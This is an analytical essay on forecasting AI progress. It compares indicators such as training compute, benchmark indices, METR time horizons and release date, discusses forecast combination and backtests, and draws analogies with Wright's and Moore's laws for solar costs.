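The pooled squared errors were about twice as large as the formula for independent shocks predicts. One reason is that shocks tend to persist, so an unusually large fall in cost one year makes another more likely the next. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with a single persistence parameter for all the technologies. They doubted that persistence was the same for every technology, but the individual series were too short to estimate it separately. Equal weights are used in forecast combination for the same reason, when there is too little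 data to estimate separate weights well.

With this correction, the expected size of the errors matched the actual size well at nearly every horizon. The correction improved the accuracy of the central forecasts by only a few per cent, even one year ahead. The central forecast for solar modules, made from solar data alone, was that the price would keep falling by roughly 10% a year from 2013. The record of the other technologies made it possible to estimate the uncertainty around that forecast, including a probability of about 5% that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

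The pooled record probably makes technological progress look more predictable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly over the full period, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. Someone forecasting in the middle of that period could not have known which technologies to drop. Even among the remaining 53, progress tended to be slower than forecast when the forecasts looked more than about 11 years ahead, though there was much less data at that range.

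### When production stops growing steadily

The choice between Moore's and Wright's laws matters when production growth changes. Suppose annual solar module production had been growing at its historical rate and then stayed flat. Cumulative production would keep rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. The table uses Lafond and colleagues' estimates to show cost as a percentage of its level when growth stopped.

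| Years after production stops growing | Moore's law | Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 90% |
| 5 | 55% | 70% |
| 10 | 30% | 58% |

The two laws' forecasts barely differ after one year, even though the industry has stopped growing, but they differ almost twofold after ten years. That gap is large enough for averaging to offer real protection. The average on a logarithmic scale is 42%, which is wrong by a factor of 1.4 whichever law is right, while picking the wrong law would give an error of a factor of nearly 2.

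A researcher using only solar modules would need a long time to learn which law to trust. The gap between the forecasts is smaller than one standard deviation of the accumulated shocks after five years, and about 1.4 standard deviations after ten. The researcher would need many technologies whose production growth clearly changed, and Nagy and colleagues say their database contains too few.

The evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Christopher Magee and others on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by annual patent output, did not grow exponentially. This favours time as the indicator. But information technologies have improved at an accelerating rate over long periods, which Nagy and colleagues take as a sign that Moore's law may do significantly worse than Wright's law over longer horizons than they could test.

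A government deciding whether to subsidise solar power can also use Wright's law to estimate how extra production would affect the cost. Moore's law can't provide this estimate because it predicts cost from time alone. But the estimate assumes that production causes the fall in cost. Lafond and colleagues warn that the causation may run the other way, because lower prices increase demand and therefore production.

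In an ordinary forecast, the value of a production indicator depends on having information about future production beyond its past trend. Farmer and Lafond give an example of how widely views of future production can differ. Extending the past growth of solar energy suggested that it could supply 20% of energy consumption by 2027, whereas an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency had solar panels generating 16% of electricity in 2050. Wright's law would give very different costs for these two production paths.

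Farmer and Lafond recommend using expert opinion alongside statistical forecasts. This kind of combination produced the largest gains in Lobo and Nair's study of company earnings. But for several decades, expert forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three, and averaging them with a cost trend would have left part of that bias in the combined forecast.

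Training compute plays roughly the same role in forecasting AI as cumulative production does in forecasting solar modules. As long as compute grows at a steady rate, forecasts based on it will be hard to distinguish from forecasts based on release date.

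## How much the compute, benchmark and algorithmic indicators overlap

Five AI forecasting indicators (training compute, ECI, the time horizon, algorithmic progress and release date) rest on only two kinds of measurement, one of what goes into AI models and one of what the models can do. Researchers derive algorithmic progress from those two, and release date is a proxy for everything that has changed over the years.

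The overlap matters because a simple average gives every forecast the same weight. Suppose the trends in ECI, time horizon, effective compute and release date all put a milestone in 2029, while training compute alone puts it in 2034. The average of the five is 2030. If the first four are versions of one trend, they can be combined into a single forecast of 2029, and averaging that with the training compute forecast gives 2031.5.

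### Training compute

When a developer publishes a model's parameter count and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it was trained on, analysts usually estimate training compute as six operations per parameter per token. Otherwise they have to estimate it from hardware or spending. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, converted OpenAI's research spending into operations, which meant guessing which chips the company used, how heavily it used them and what it paid. They also cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that the training compute of frontier models grows 4–5-fold a year.

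Compute estimates are now missing for many frontier models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a single-author preprint, audited the public record up to 12 August 2026. It found compute estimates, mostly Epoch's, for all 35 open-weight models in its sample (those whose parameters anyone can download), but for only 8 of the 27 closed models and none of the closed models released in 2026. Because the gaps depend on who built a model and when, a forecaster can't assume that the models without estimates resemble the others.

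A forecaster can estimate the compute of 2026's leading models by extending the trend of 4–5-fold growth. But that estimate depends only on the date, so a forecast based on it is effectively a forecast based on release date. Wright's law had the same problem when future production was unknown.

### One scale from many benchmarks

The method behind ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted

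score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α a slope for each benchmark and σ the logistic function. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The data fit equally well if every C and D shifts by the same amount, or if the whole scale stretches and the slopes shrink to match, so Ho and colleagues fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1.

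The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). On a benchmark with a slope of 4, that growth raises the best models' score from 50% to 90% in one year, so single benchmarks yield only short series.

ECI uses the same method with different units. Ho and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and ECI sets them at 130 and 150, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year. That is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has estimated since September 2024.

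The average combines a slower period with a faster one. When Ho and colleagues allowed the slope to change once, it rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in spring 2024. But the same test detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated series that had none. They recommend using the test only to flag possible accelerations for further study.

The weights that ECI gives to its benchmarks depend on which benchmarks exist and how many models have been tested on each one, not on a deliberate choice. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make its questions count about twice as much. The index therefore has the same weakness as an average that includes two versions of one forecast.

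A single number also misses some differences between models. Some Claude models do better than their capability score predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern. If one company overtakes another, part of the change in the record score may come from which benchmarks are included. Estimates of the newest benchmarks' difficulty are uncertain, and probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet.

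### Time horizons and their errors

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results on short tasks as well as long ones, so failures on short tasks can change the headline time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives an example with Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours. When METR replaced every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the curve could be steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

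Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit also included a penalty that made every curve too shallow. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The table gives METR's estimates of the main errors that remain.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon of recent models |
|---|---|
| Which tasks the suite happens to include | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
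| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower with other reasonable curves |
| Inclusion of tasks that are public | Usually 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 without them |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, with a plausible range of 0–60% |

The last error is large because the human completion times are imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. The recorded lengths of the longest tasks are probably too high, as the largest values in noisy data usually are, and this inflates the time horizons of the strongest models.

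These errors are large compared with the differences between rival trends. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. If horizons had doubled every 143 days from there, the best model ten months later would have reached just under 8 hours. Opus 4.6 arrived at about that time, and its 12 hours put it well ahead of the trend. On METR's private tasks alone, its horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, slightly behind. A forecaster scoring the trend would get a different sign for the error depending on which tasks counted. (METR had also moved to a new task suite between the two measurements.)

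The part of the suite that matters most can be very small. According to the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot*, METR's data held only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range the leading models of 2025 had reached. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the original study's main authors, says that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

Changing the task suite also changed the scale. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both versions and found that one doubling on the old version corresponded to 1.21 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that rate, the old trend of one doubling every 207 days would become one every 172 days with no change in the models. Poleg, who charts METR's results file on his website, gives METR's fitted doubling time as about 188 days over the whole record and 129 days since 2023. Some of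 the drop from 207 days to 188 may therefore come from the new tasks, though seven models are too few to estimate how much.

Time horizons for the newest models are hard to measure because there are too few long tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026, it noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The tracker lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon. The compute and horizon records are therefore both weakest for the newest models, which forecasters most need to know about.

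### Two measures of much the same thing

The time horizon and ECI have different units but are strongly correlated. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from their capability score, using about 60% of the models with both measures, then tested it on the rest. The score accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizons (R² = 0.85). Half of the single benchmarks with enough data for the same test accounted for 62% or less.

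Fithian and his co-author, Drew Nguyen, found something similar within METR's own data. Their statistical model re-estimates each AI system's horizon and also gives the system an ability score. After rescaling, the ability scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). The re-estimated horizons matched less closely, and some fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The published horizon therefore behaves much like a general score for ability on software tasks, expressed in hours. The re-estimated horizons differed most from the published ones for systems with horizons of 2–15 minutes and hardly at all for the strongest systems, so the correction does little to improve a forecast that starts from today's frontier.

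A small version of the combination puzzle also appeared when METR tested different curves. The curve that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used one slope for all AI models, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each added more noise than information.

None of this gives the correlation between the errors of a forecast from ECI and one from time horizons. Any two series that rise for years will have a high R², even if they rise for unrelated reasons. A forecaster needs to know whether ECI and the horizon depart from their trends in the same years. The one clear departure so far suggests that they do, because both trends became steeper in 2024. Ho and colleagues estimate that the slope increased by a factor of about 1.75 for the horizon and 1.95 for their own score. The same reasoning models probably caused both changes, so the horizon adds little evidence that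 the faster pace will last.

### Algorithmic progress as a remainder

Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 37), and Ho and colleagues about 6-fold (range 1 to 50). Both estimates are the capability growth left after subtracting the part due to compute.

Ho and colleagues begin with

C = k·log F + b

where F is training compute, k is the capability gained for each unit of log compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Over one year, capability rises by ΔC, log compute by g and algorithm quality by Δb, so

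ΔC = k·g + Δb

Algorithmic progress is the extra compute that would have produced the same gain as Δb. In logarithms it is

a = Δb/k = ΔC/k − g

The estimate of k comes from three families of four models each. Models within a family differ in compute but use the same algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of Epoch's range, then g is 1.50, and compute explains 0.168 × 1.50 = 0.25 of the yearly 0.55 units. The other 0.30 is attributed to algorithms and is equivalent to a 5.9-fold gain in compute.

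The choice of family makes a large difference. The table repeats this calculation with each family's k and compares it with the published estimate.

| Model family | k | Growth in effective compute | Algorithmic progress, calculated as above | Published estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 21-fold | 4.7-fold | 5-fold (2–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 16-fold | 3.5-fold | 4-fold (1–10) |
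| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 98-fold | 22-fold | 20-fold (7–50) |

All three rows use the same frontier and the same growth in compute. With a lower k, compute explains less of the progress, so more is attributed to algorithms, and dividing that remainder by k magnifies it. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

Estimates also depend on which models count as the frontier. Using the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, raised the central estimate from 6-fold to 9-fold. Both calculations assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test.

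The formula for a has an awkward consequence for anyone who forecasts from effective compute. Adding g to both sides gives

g + a = ΔC/k

The left side is the growth of effective compute, and the right side contains only capability and k, because compute has cancelled out. If compute actually grew 3-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold, the estimate of algorithmic progress would rise from 5.9-fold to 8.8-fold, and effective compute would still grow 26-fold. A forecaster who extrapolates the growth of effective compute and then converts it back into capability with the same k therefore gets the original capability trend.

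Whitfill and colleagues use the same subtraction with the time horizon in place of the capability score. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a 1% increase in compute went with a horizon about 0.45% longer. Horizons double every 207 days, or grow 3.4-fold a year, which would take a 15-fold increase in effective compute. Dividing by the 4.5-fold yearly growth in compute leaves 3.3-fold for algorithms, close to their published figure.

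The same calculation gives 11-fold with the faster doubling time of 143 days that Kwa and colleagues found for 2024. So if capability growth speeds up and compute growth doesn't, estimates of algorithmic progress rise automatically. A forecaster who then cites faster algorithmic progress as a second reason to expect early AGI counts the same acceleration twice.

The model families add new information because k comes from comparing models of different sizes, not from the trend over time. But a handful of families, most from one developer, is a weak basis for estimating k, which can change the result fivefold.

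### What release date already contains

Release date predicts the time horizons of leading models almost perfectly. METR reported an R² of 0.98 when it regressed log horizon on release date (cited in Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*). Training compute or any other indicator could therefore add at most 2% to the variation explained, and some of that 2% must be measurement error.

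Release date explains less across a wider range of models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a 6 July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard, using the 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks (one model at two reasoning settings counts as two configurations). He used factor analysis, which estimates a few underlying scores that account for the correlations between benchmarks. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor.

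Zhu then repeated the analysis after removing the part of each benchmark's scores that release date could predict. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the fall is −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the fall may be due to chance. For the 58 configurations with known training compute, removing date alone cut the share by 16.5 points, while removing date and compute together cut it by only 9.3. Zhu attributes this to later models also being larger, which means the two predictors share much of the same variation.

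That explanation is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly. Removing compute can also shrink the other factors, which pushes the first factor's share back up. The fall from 16.5 to 9.3 points is also small compared with the width of the interval.

The same study includes a prediction test that is more useful to a forecaster. Zhu left out each benchmark of paid professional or multi-step work in turn and predicted its scores. Release date and model scale explained 46% of the variation, while the average of the remaining benchmarks explained 77%. Benchmarks therefore add considerable information about individual models beyond date and scale. But the leaderboard includes small, cheap models released alongside large ones, and this information mostly helps to tell such models apart. It helps much less in forecasting next year's record score, which depends only on the leading model.

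### Seven models with both measurements

To separate the effect of compute from that of date, a forecaster needs models with both a compute estimate and a capability score. Of the 62 systems in Costa's sample, 26 have a METR horizon, and all 26 are closed. Compute estimates exist mostly for open-weight models, so only seven systems have both.

A smooth line through seven points can't show whether compute, algorithms, data or a change in testing caused the rise. Seven points also give little basis for unequal weights, because weights estimated from seven past errors did worse than equal weights in the earlier three-forecast example.

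The capability data also come largely from one source. METR's time-horizon programme produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) in Costa's record. By a standard index of concentration, the whole record is equivalent to about 1.9 equally represented sources. All 52 METR results depend on the same tasks and scoring, so a flaw in either would affect every one. They may also cover only 26 models, because METR reads two horizons, at 50% and 80%, from each model's curve. In that case, the true concentration would be worse than the count suggests.

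Costa chose his sample partly to study the link between compute and capability, and he describes it as an audit sample rather than a census. METR would make up a smaller share of a record with more scores from ordinary benchmarks. But such a record would not add compute estimates for closed models, and the lack of those estimates is what limits the comparison.

### When compute slows

Indicators that have moved together can still give very different forecasts if one cause of progress changes. Whitfill and colleagues work out a case in which growth in compute slows.

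Their model has two parts. In the first, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same proportion. In the second, researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need compute. Ideas may become harder to find, so compute for experiments has to keep growing for algorithms to improve at a steady rate. If training and experiments each take a constant share of total compute, it follows that

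growth rate of horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

where both rates are logarithmic. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, because algorithmic progress slows as well.

They applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, which the press reported in September 2025. In those forecasts, compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

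The delay is longer for the 80% horizon because it is further behind, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown. In a simplified version, horizons double twice a year until 2028 and at a third of that rate afterwards. Starting in 2026, a milestone six doublings away arrives in 2031 instead of 2029, two years late. A milestone eight doublings away arrives in 2034 instead of 2030, four years late.

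The evidence for the first part of the model comes from the Llama and Qwen families, where one common slope explained 91% of the within-family variation in log horizons. But Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text, so the ratio of data to model size varied within that family. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training loss (a measure of prediction error), and the figure rose to 95%. The gains leveled off somewhat in the largest models. Allowing for that lengthens the delays, so that a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

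The second part is more doubtful because it assumes that only compute limits research, which rules out AI systems speeding up research without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this. When they added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, but that version doesn't include AI researchers either.

The table shows what different assumptions imply for ECI if it has been rising by 14 points a year while compute grew 4.5-fold. The middle forecast assumes that algorithms keep improving at their past rate regardless of compute, and uses Ho and colleagues' split of 46% of progress from compute and 54% from algorithms.

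| Yearly growth in compute | Forecast from release date | Forecast if algorithms don't depend on compute | Forecast if algorithms depend on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold, as in the past | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2.1-fold (half the logarithmic rate) | 14 | 10.8 | 7 |
| None | 14 | 7.6 | 0 |

The past record is like the first row, where all three forecasts agree, so it can't show which is right. Their errors would also be identical, so a forecaster computing error correlations would conclude that it made no difference which one to use.

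A forecaster might still want to average the first and last forecasts as insurance. Let r be the new growth rate of compute divided by the old one, in logarithms, and w the weight on release date. The combined forecast is

14 × (w + (1 − w)r)

Now suppose that a share s of progress would continue even if compute stopped growing. The expected gain is then

14 × (s + (1 − s)r)

The two expressions are equal when w = s, so the right weight on the release-date forecast is the share of progress that doesn't depend on growth in compute. That share is a matter of cause and effect, and we can't estimate it from past errors because r has stayed close to 1, so every weight gave nearly the same forecast. Choosing equal weights means assuming that exactly half of progress would continue without more compute.

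Other causes of progress may also change without changing the trend much. Ge and colleagues suggest that improvements in basic language models drove the growth in time horizons at first, and that training in reasoning then became the main driver. Their model multiplies the two contributions, each of which follows an S-shaped curve. The combined curve can look exponential for years and then flatten when no new technique arrives.

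Their simplest version, a single S-curve fitted to models released up to November 2025, already looks wrong. It put the point of fastest growth in June 2025, and an S-curve can at most double after that point. METR estimated a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 six months later, which is far more than double even allowing for the new task suite. The version with two curves is harder to rule out, because it put the point of fastest growth for reasoning in June 2026, after METR's measurements had become unreliable for the longest horizons.

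The best recent evidence on s comes from METR's work inside Anthropic, where the company's index of test results rose almost twice as fast after October 2025 without faster growth in compute to explain it. That could not have happened if progress were strictly proportional to compute. It suggests that s is above zero, at least for tasks that are easy to check, and that a forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should not adopt the full seven-year delay. But a technique that speeds up progress while compute is growing quickly might depend on that growth, so one company's results over one year are not enough to determine the weight.

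## Testing indicators and combinations against past AI progress

A backtest can show which indicators would have forecast past AI progress well. The most direct comparison of training compute and release date as indicators is by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who tested six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. They didn't score an average of the six, so their results help in choosing an indicator but don't show whether a combination would have done better. We can still use their figures to calculate how weakly correlated the methods' errors would have to be for an average to do better.

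### Six routes from compute or date to a score

Each route starts from a model's training compute or its release date. Two routes go directly from there to the benchmark score along an S-shaped curve. The other four first predict a general measure of capability, then convert it to a score:

capability = a + b × input

score = σ(k + m × capability)

One measure of capability is the first principal component of the benchmark scores, a weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where users choose which of two models' answers they prefer.

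The extra step lets the forecaster use more data. Pimpale and colleagues wanted to forecast the frontier, which consists of the few models that no earlier model had beaten (or, for the compute routes, that no model trained with less compute had beaten). A direct route fits its curve to only those few, while a two-step route uses them only for the straight line and fits the curve to all the models.

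They used six benchmarks and 38 open-weight models released from March 2023 to September 2024, and sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each route on the first group to forecast the second, then on the first two to forecast the third, and then on the first three to forecast the fourth.

A preliminary test used one known fact about each model to predict the scores of all the models in each new group. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 0.068 is 6.8 percentage points.

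| Known about the new model | RMSE, all models |
|---|---|
| Benchmark component (leaving out the benchmark to be predicted) | 0.068 |
| Elo rating | 0.080 |
| Training compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

Release date does worst here because it is the same for a small model and a large one released together. But this test uses models that already exist, and someone forecasting next year's frontier has to predict the next model's Elo rating or component first. The second test therefore scored the complete routes, including that first prediction, on frontier models only.

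| Route to the benchmark score | RMSE, frontier models | Averaging with the best route helps if the error correlation is below |
|---|---|---|
| Date, through the benchmark component | 0.082 | – |
| Date, through Elo | 0.095 | 0.72 |
| Compute, through the benchmark component | 0.105 | 0.53 |
| Compute alone | 0.119 | 0.31 |
| Date alone | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| Compute, through Elo | 0.197 | −0.58 |

Release date predicted better than compute on both two-step routes and slightly worse on the direct one, even though the test favoured compute. The compute routes used the actual compute of the models being forecast, which a forecaster would have had to guess. The tests of Wright's law favoured cumulative production in the same way.

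The evidence is thin, however. By a count from the scores Pimpale and colleagues published, about seven models set roughly 14 clear records across the six benchmarks during the test periods, some of which lasted only two months. The records are also only among open-weight models, so they exclude the GPT, Claude and Gemini models that led the field. Some of the scores look faulty too. Qwen2.5-72B scores 1% on the hard mathematics problems, while its predecessor scores 38%. The drop is more likely due to a marking problem than a loss of ability.

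### What an average of the routes would have needed

The last column of the table applies the equal-weight condition to the best route paired with each of the others. An error correlation only makes sense for forecasts of the same outcomes, so the limit of 0.72 is the most informative. Both routes in that pair start from release date and so are tested on the same frontier models. The compute routes are tested on the models that did best for their compute, which are partly different.

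We don't know whether the two date routes' errors have a correlation below 0.72. Both routes extend a trend over time, and an unexpected jump in a benchmark score affects both. But the benchmark component and Elo measure somewhat different things. Across models, one explains 74% of the variation in the other. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) also suggests that user preference tracks capability less closely than another benchmark index does. Its capability scores have a rank correlation of 0.93 with Epoch's index, but only 0.70 (ignoring the sign) with rankings on LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena. These are correlations of levels, so they are weak evidence about the correlation of errors. If the error correlation was 0.5, the average would have had an RMSE of 0.077, 6% below the best route's, and if it was 0.9, an RMSE of 0.086, 5% above.

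An RMSE includes bias, so the correlation in this calculation is measured around zero instead of around each route's mean error. A bias that both routes share therefore counts as correlation. If both were 0.06 too low on average and their errors were otherwise unrelated, the correlation would be about 0.46. The published figures also pool errors from several benchmarks and periods, so all the limits are approximate.

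An average of all six routes would have beaten the best one only if every pair had a correlation below about 0.34. But forecasters did not know the best route in advance, and might reasonably have chosen compute alone, since earlier research had found a close relationship between compute and performance. Compute alone had an RMSE of 0.119, which the six-route average would have beaten at any correlation up to about 0.97 shared by all pairs. As in the economic studies, averaging looks much better when compared with a plausible choice than with the route that turned out to be best. Pimpale and colleagues have published their code, so anyone could calculate the actual correlations to replace these limits.

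### Forecasts for the start of 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores for January 2026 on three benchmarks of longer, practical tasks: SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research). They used the second-best method, which predicts Elo from date and then benchmark scores from Elo, because most developers no longer published training compute, while almost every leading model had an Elo rating.

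They made separate forecasts for weak and strong "elicitation", the effort that goes into the tools and prompts around a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple set-up and 62% with the best public one. For January 2026, they forecast 54% with weak elicitation and 87% with strong. The choice of elicitation level matters far more than the choice between the best two routes.

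Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts of 421 people the website AI Digest had surveyed about a year earlier. The table compares both with Pimpale and colleagues' strong-elicitation forecasts, except on RE-Bench, where it uses their weak-elicitation forecast because they had no data for strong elicitation. A RE-Bench score of 1 matches human experts.

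| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Survey median | Simple average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 87.5% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 64% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 0.92 | 1.13 |

The trend and the survey missed in the same direction every time, so the absolute error of their average was exactly the mean of theirs, and the average never beat the better forecast. This test covers only three outcomes from one year, but the errors didn't cancel even though a statistical trend and a survey are about as different as two AI forecasts can be.

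The trend forecast for RE-Bench was the furthest off. The forecast date for reaching expert level was around December 2026, but the best model passed that level a year earlier (on five of the seven tasks). Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative, because they fitted it mostly to models from before the reasoning era.

The SWE-bench Verified result is harder to interpret because doubts about the benchmark have grown. Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of the problems were faulty and did not think this explained why scores stopped near 80%. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those audited (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84%, so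 a forecast of 87% could be too high even if it was right about the model's ability. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores.

### A backtest across a change in the trend

Pimpale and colleagues' backtest ends in September 2024, just as reasoning models arrived. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their capability score from the beginning of that month and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the next year. They chose the date to make the test as hard as possible, and every model that set a new record afterwards was a reasoning model.

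The size of the error depends on the growth rate the forecaster assumes. Suppose a forecaster had started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 1.81 in June 2024 and assumed growth of 0.352 units a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimate for the period before spring 2024. The forecast for August 2025 would have been 2.21. GPT-5 scored 2.65, so the forecast would have missed about half of the actual gain.

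The test uses one starting date and one indicator, so it produces a single error, with no other indicator's error to compare it with. Averaging in a compute trend would probably not have helped, because the surprise came from a new training technique, which a steady compute trend would not have predicted either.

In a more recent backtest, *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) forecast how well 19 fixed models would each do on the following year's questions in 12 dated collections, such as patents and biomedical papers. Using only the latest year's accuracy cut the average absolute error by about a third compared with using the mean of all past years. With monthly data the cut was about a fifth, and methods that modelled the trend did better still.

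Equal weighting did worse in this test, but it averaged scores from different past dates rather than different indicators. When accuracy drifts, an old score is biased, and averaging it with newer ones keeps part of the bias. A forecaster who combines indicators should therefore update each one first. For example, averaging a current benchmark trend with a compute trend fitted to 2023 data combines indicators that differ in date as well as in source.

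One of the forecasting methods in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) is a combination, a weighted ensemble of fitted curves. But the paper's methods use the early part of a single training run to forecast the rest. Data are plentiful there, whereas the AI frontier produces only a few new records a year.

### What a fair test requires

Suppose a researcher wants to compare combining indicators with choosing the best one. The researcher fixes the rules in advance and forecasts a capability index every quarter from January 2024, for 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead.

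To limit each forecast to what was known at the time, the researcher has to exclude later data as well as later models. Epoch AI refits ECI as results come in, so the researcher has to refit the index using only results published by the forecast date. Forecasts based on compute have to forecast compute too. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their component only to earlier models, but they also fitted curves to 2023 models' scores on MMLU-PRO, a general knowledge test that came out in 2024, so nobody could have made that forecast at the time.

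All the methods must also forecast the same outcomes on the same scale, which is difficult when a benchmark changes. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU-PRO and its predecessor, MMLU. If the new test were harder by a constant amount, the line relating the two sets of scores would have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.98 on a logistic scale, 1.31 in plain percentages and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. A forecast carried over from the old test to the new one could look accurate or badly wrong depending on the scale. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take 23 models with scores on both tests. For the two versions of METR's time-horizon suite, it would take 31 models, and seven have scores on both.

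Some outcomes are also measured better than others. In *The Price of Intelligence*, the median standard error of a capability score is 0.197 for models from 2024 and 0.097 for those from 2026, because developers and leaderboards test newer frontier models on more benchmarks. The variance of the measurement error is about four times as large for the older models, which a backtest depends on most. Some of the apparent forecast error for 2024 will therefore be error in measuring the outcome.

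The test should then compare an equal-weight average of the indicators' forecasts with the forecast from the indicator that has the lowest MSE so far, reselected at each date. It should also include a no-change forecast and a simple release-date trend, since neither method is worth using if it can't beat them.

The researcher should report the results separately for each horizon. Compute and release date give similar forecasts a year ahead but may diverge later, and a pooled score would mostly reflect the short forecasts because there are more of them. Between January 2024 and October 2026 there are 11 separate three-month periods, five of six months, two of a year and only one of two years, so there is almost no test data for the longest horizon, which matters most for AI timelines.

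### Why accuracy tests rarely separate two combinations

Even a well-designed test may find no clear winner. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that this explains the puzzle, because the usual tests of accuracy can hardly ever detect that estimated weights are better than equal ones.

One simulation combined two forecasts whose optimal weights were 0.25 and 0.75. It used half of each series to estimate the weights and the other half to score the forecasts. With fewer than 1,000 observations, a test of whether estimated weights beat equal weights detected the difference less than half the time.

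One reason is that both combinations contain the same forecasts, so their errors are nearly the same. Another is that small mistakes in the weights barely raise the MSE. If the weight is off by δ, the MSE rises by V·δ², where V is again the variance of the gap between the two forecasts, so halving the mistake cuts the increase to a quarter. Frazier and colleagues show that the smallest difference in weights that the standard test can reliably detect shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that difference takes 16 times as much data.

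In simulations where the optimal weights were only slightly unequal, the standard test detected the difference about 1% of the time, with either 1,000 or 5,000 observations. A corrected test, which accounts for the forecaster estimating the forecasting models before the weights, detected it 15% of the time with 1,000 observations and 65% with 5,000. "No significant difference" is therefore very weak evidence that equal weights are as good as any others.

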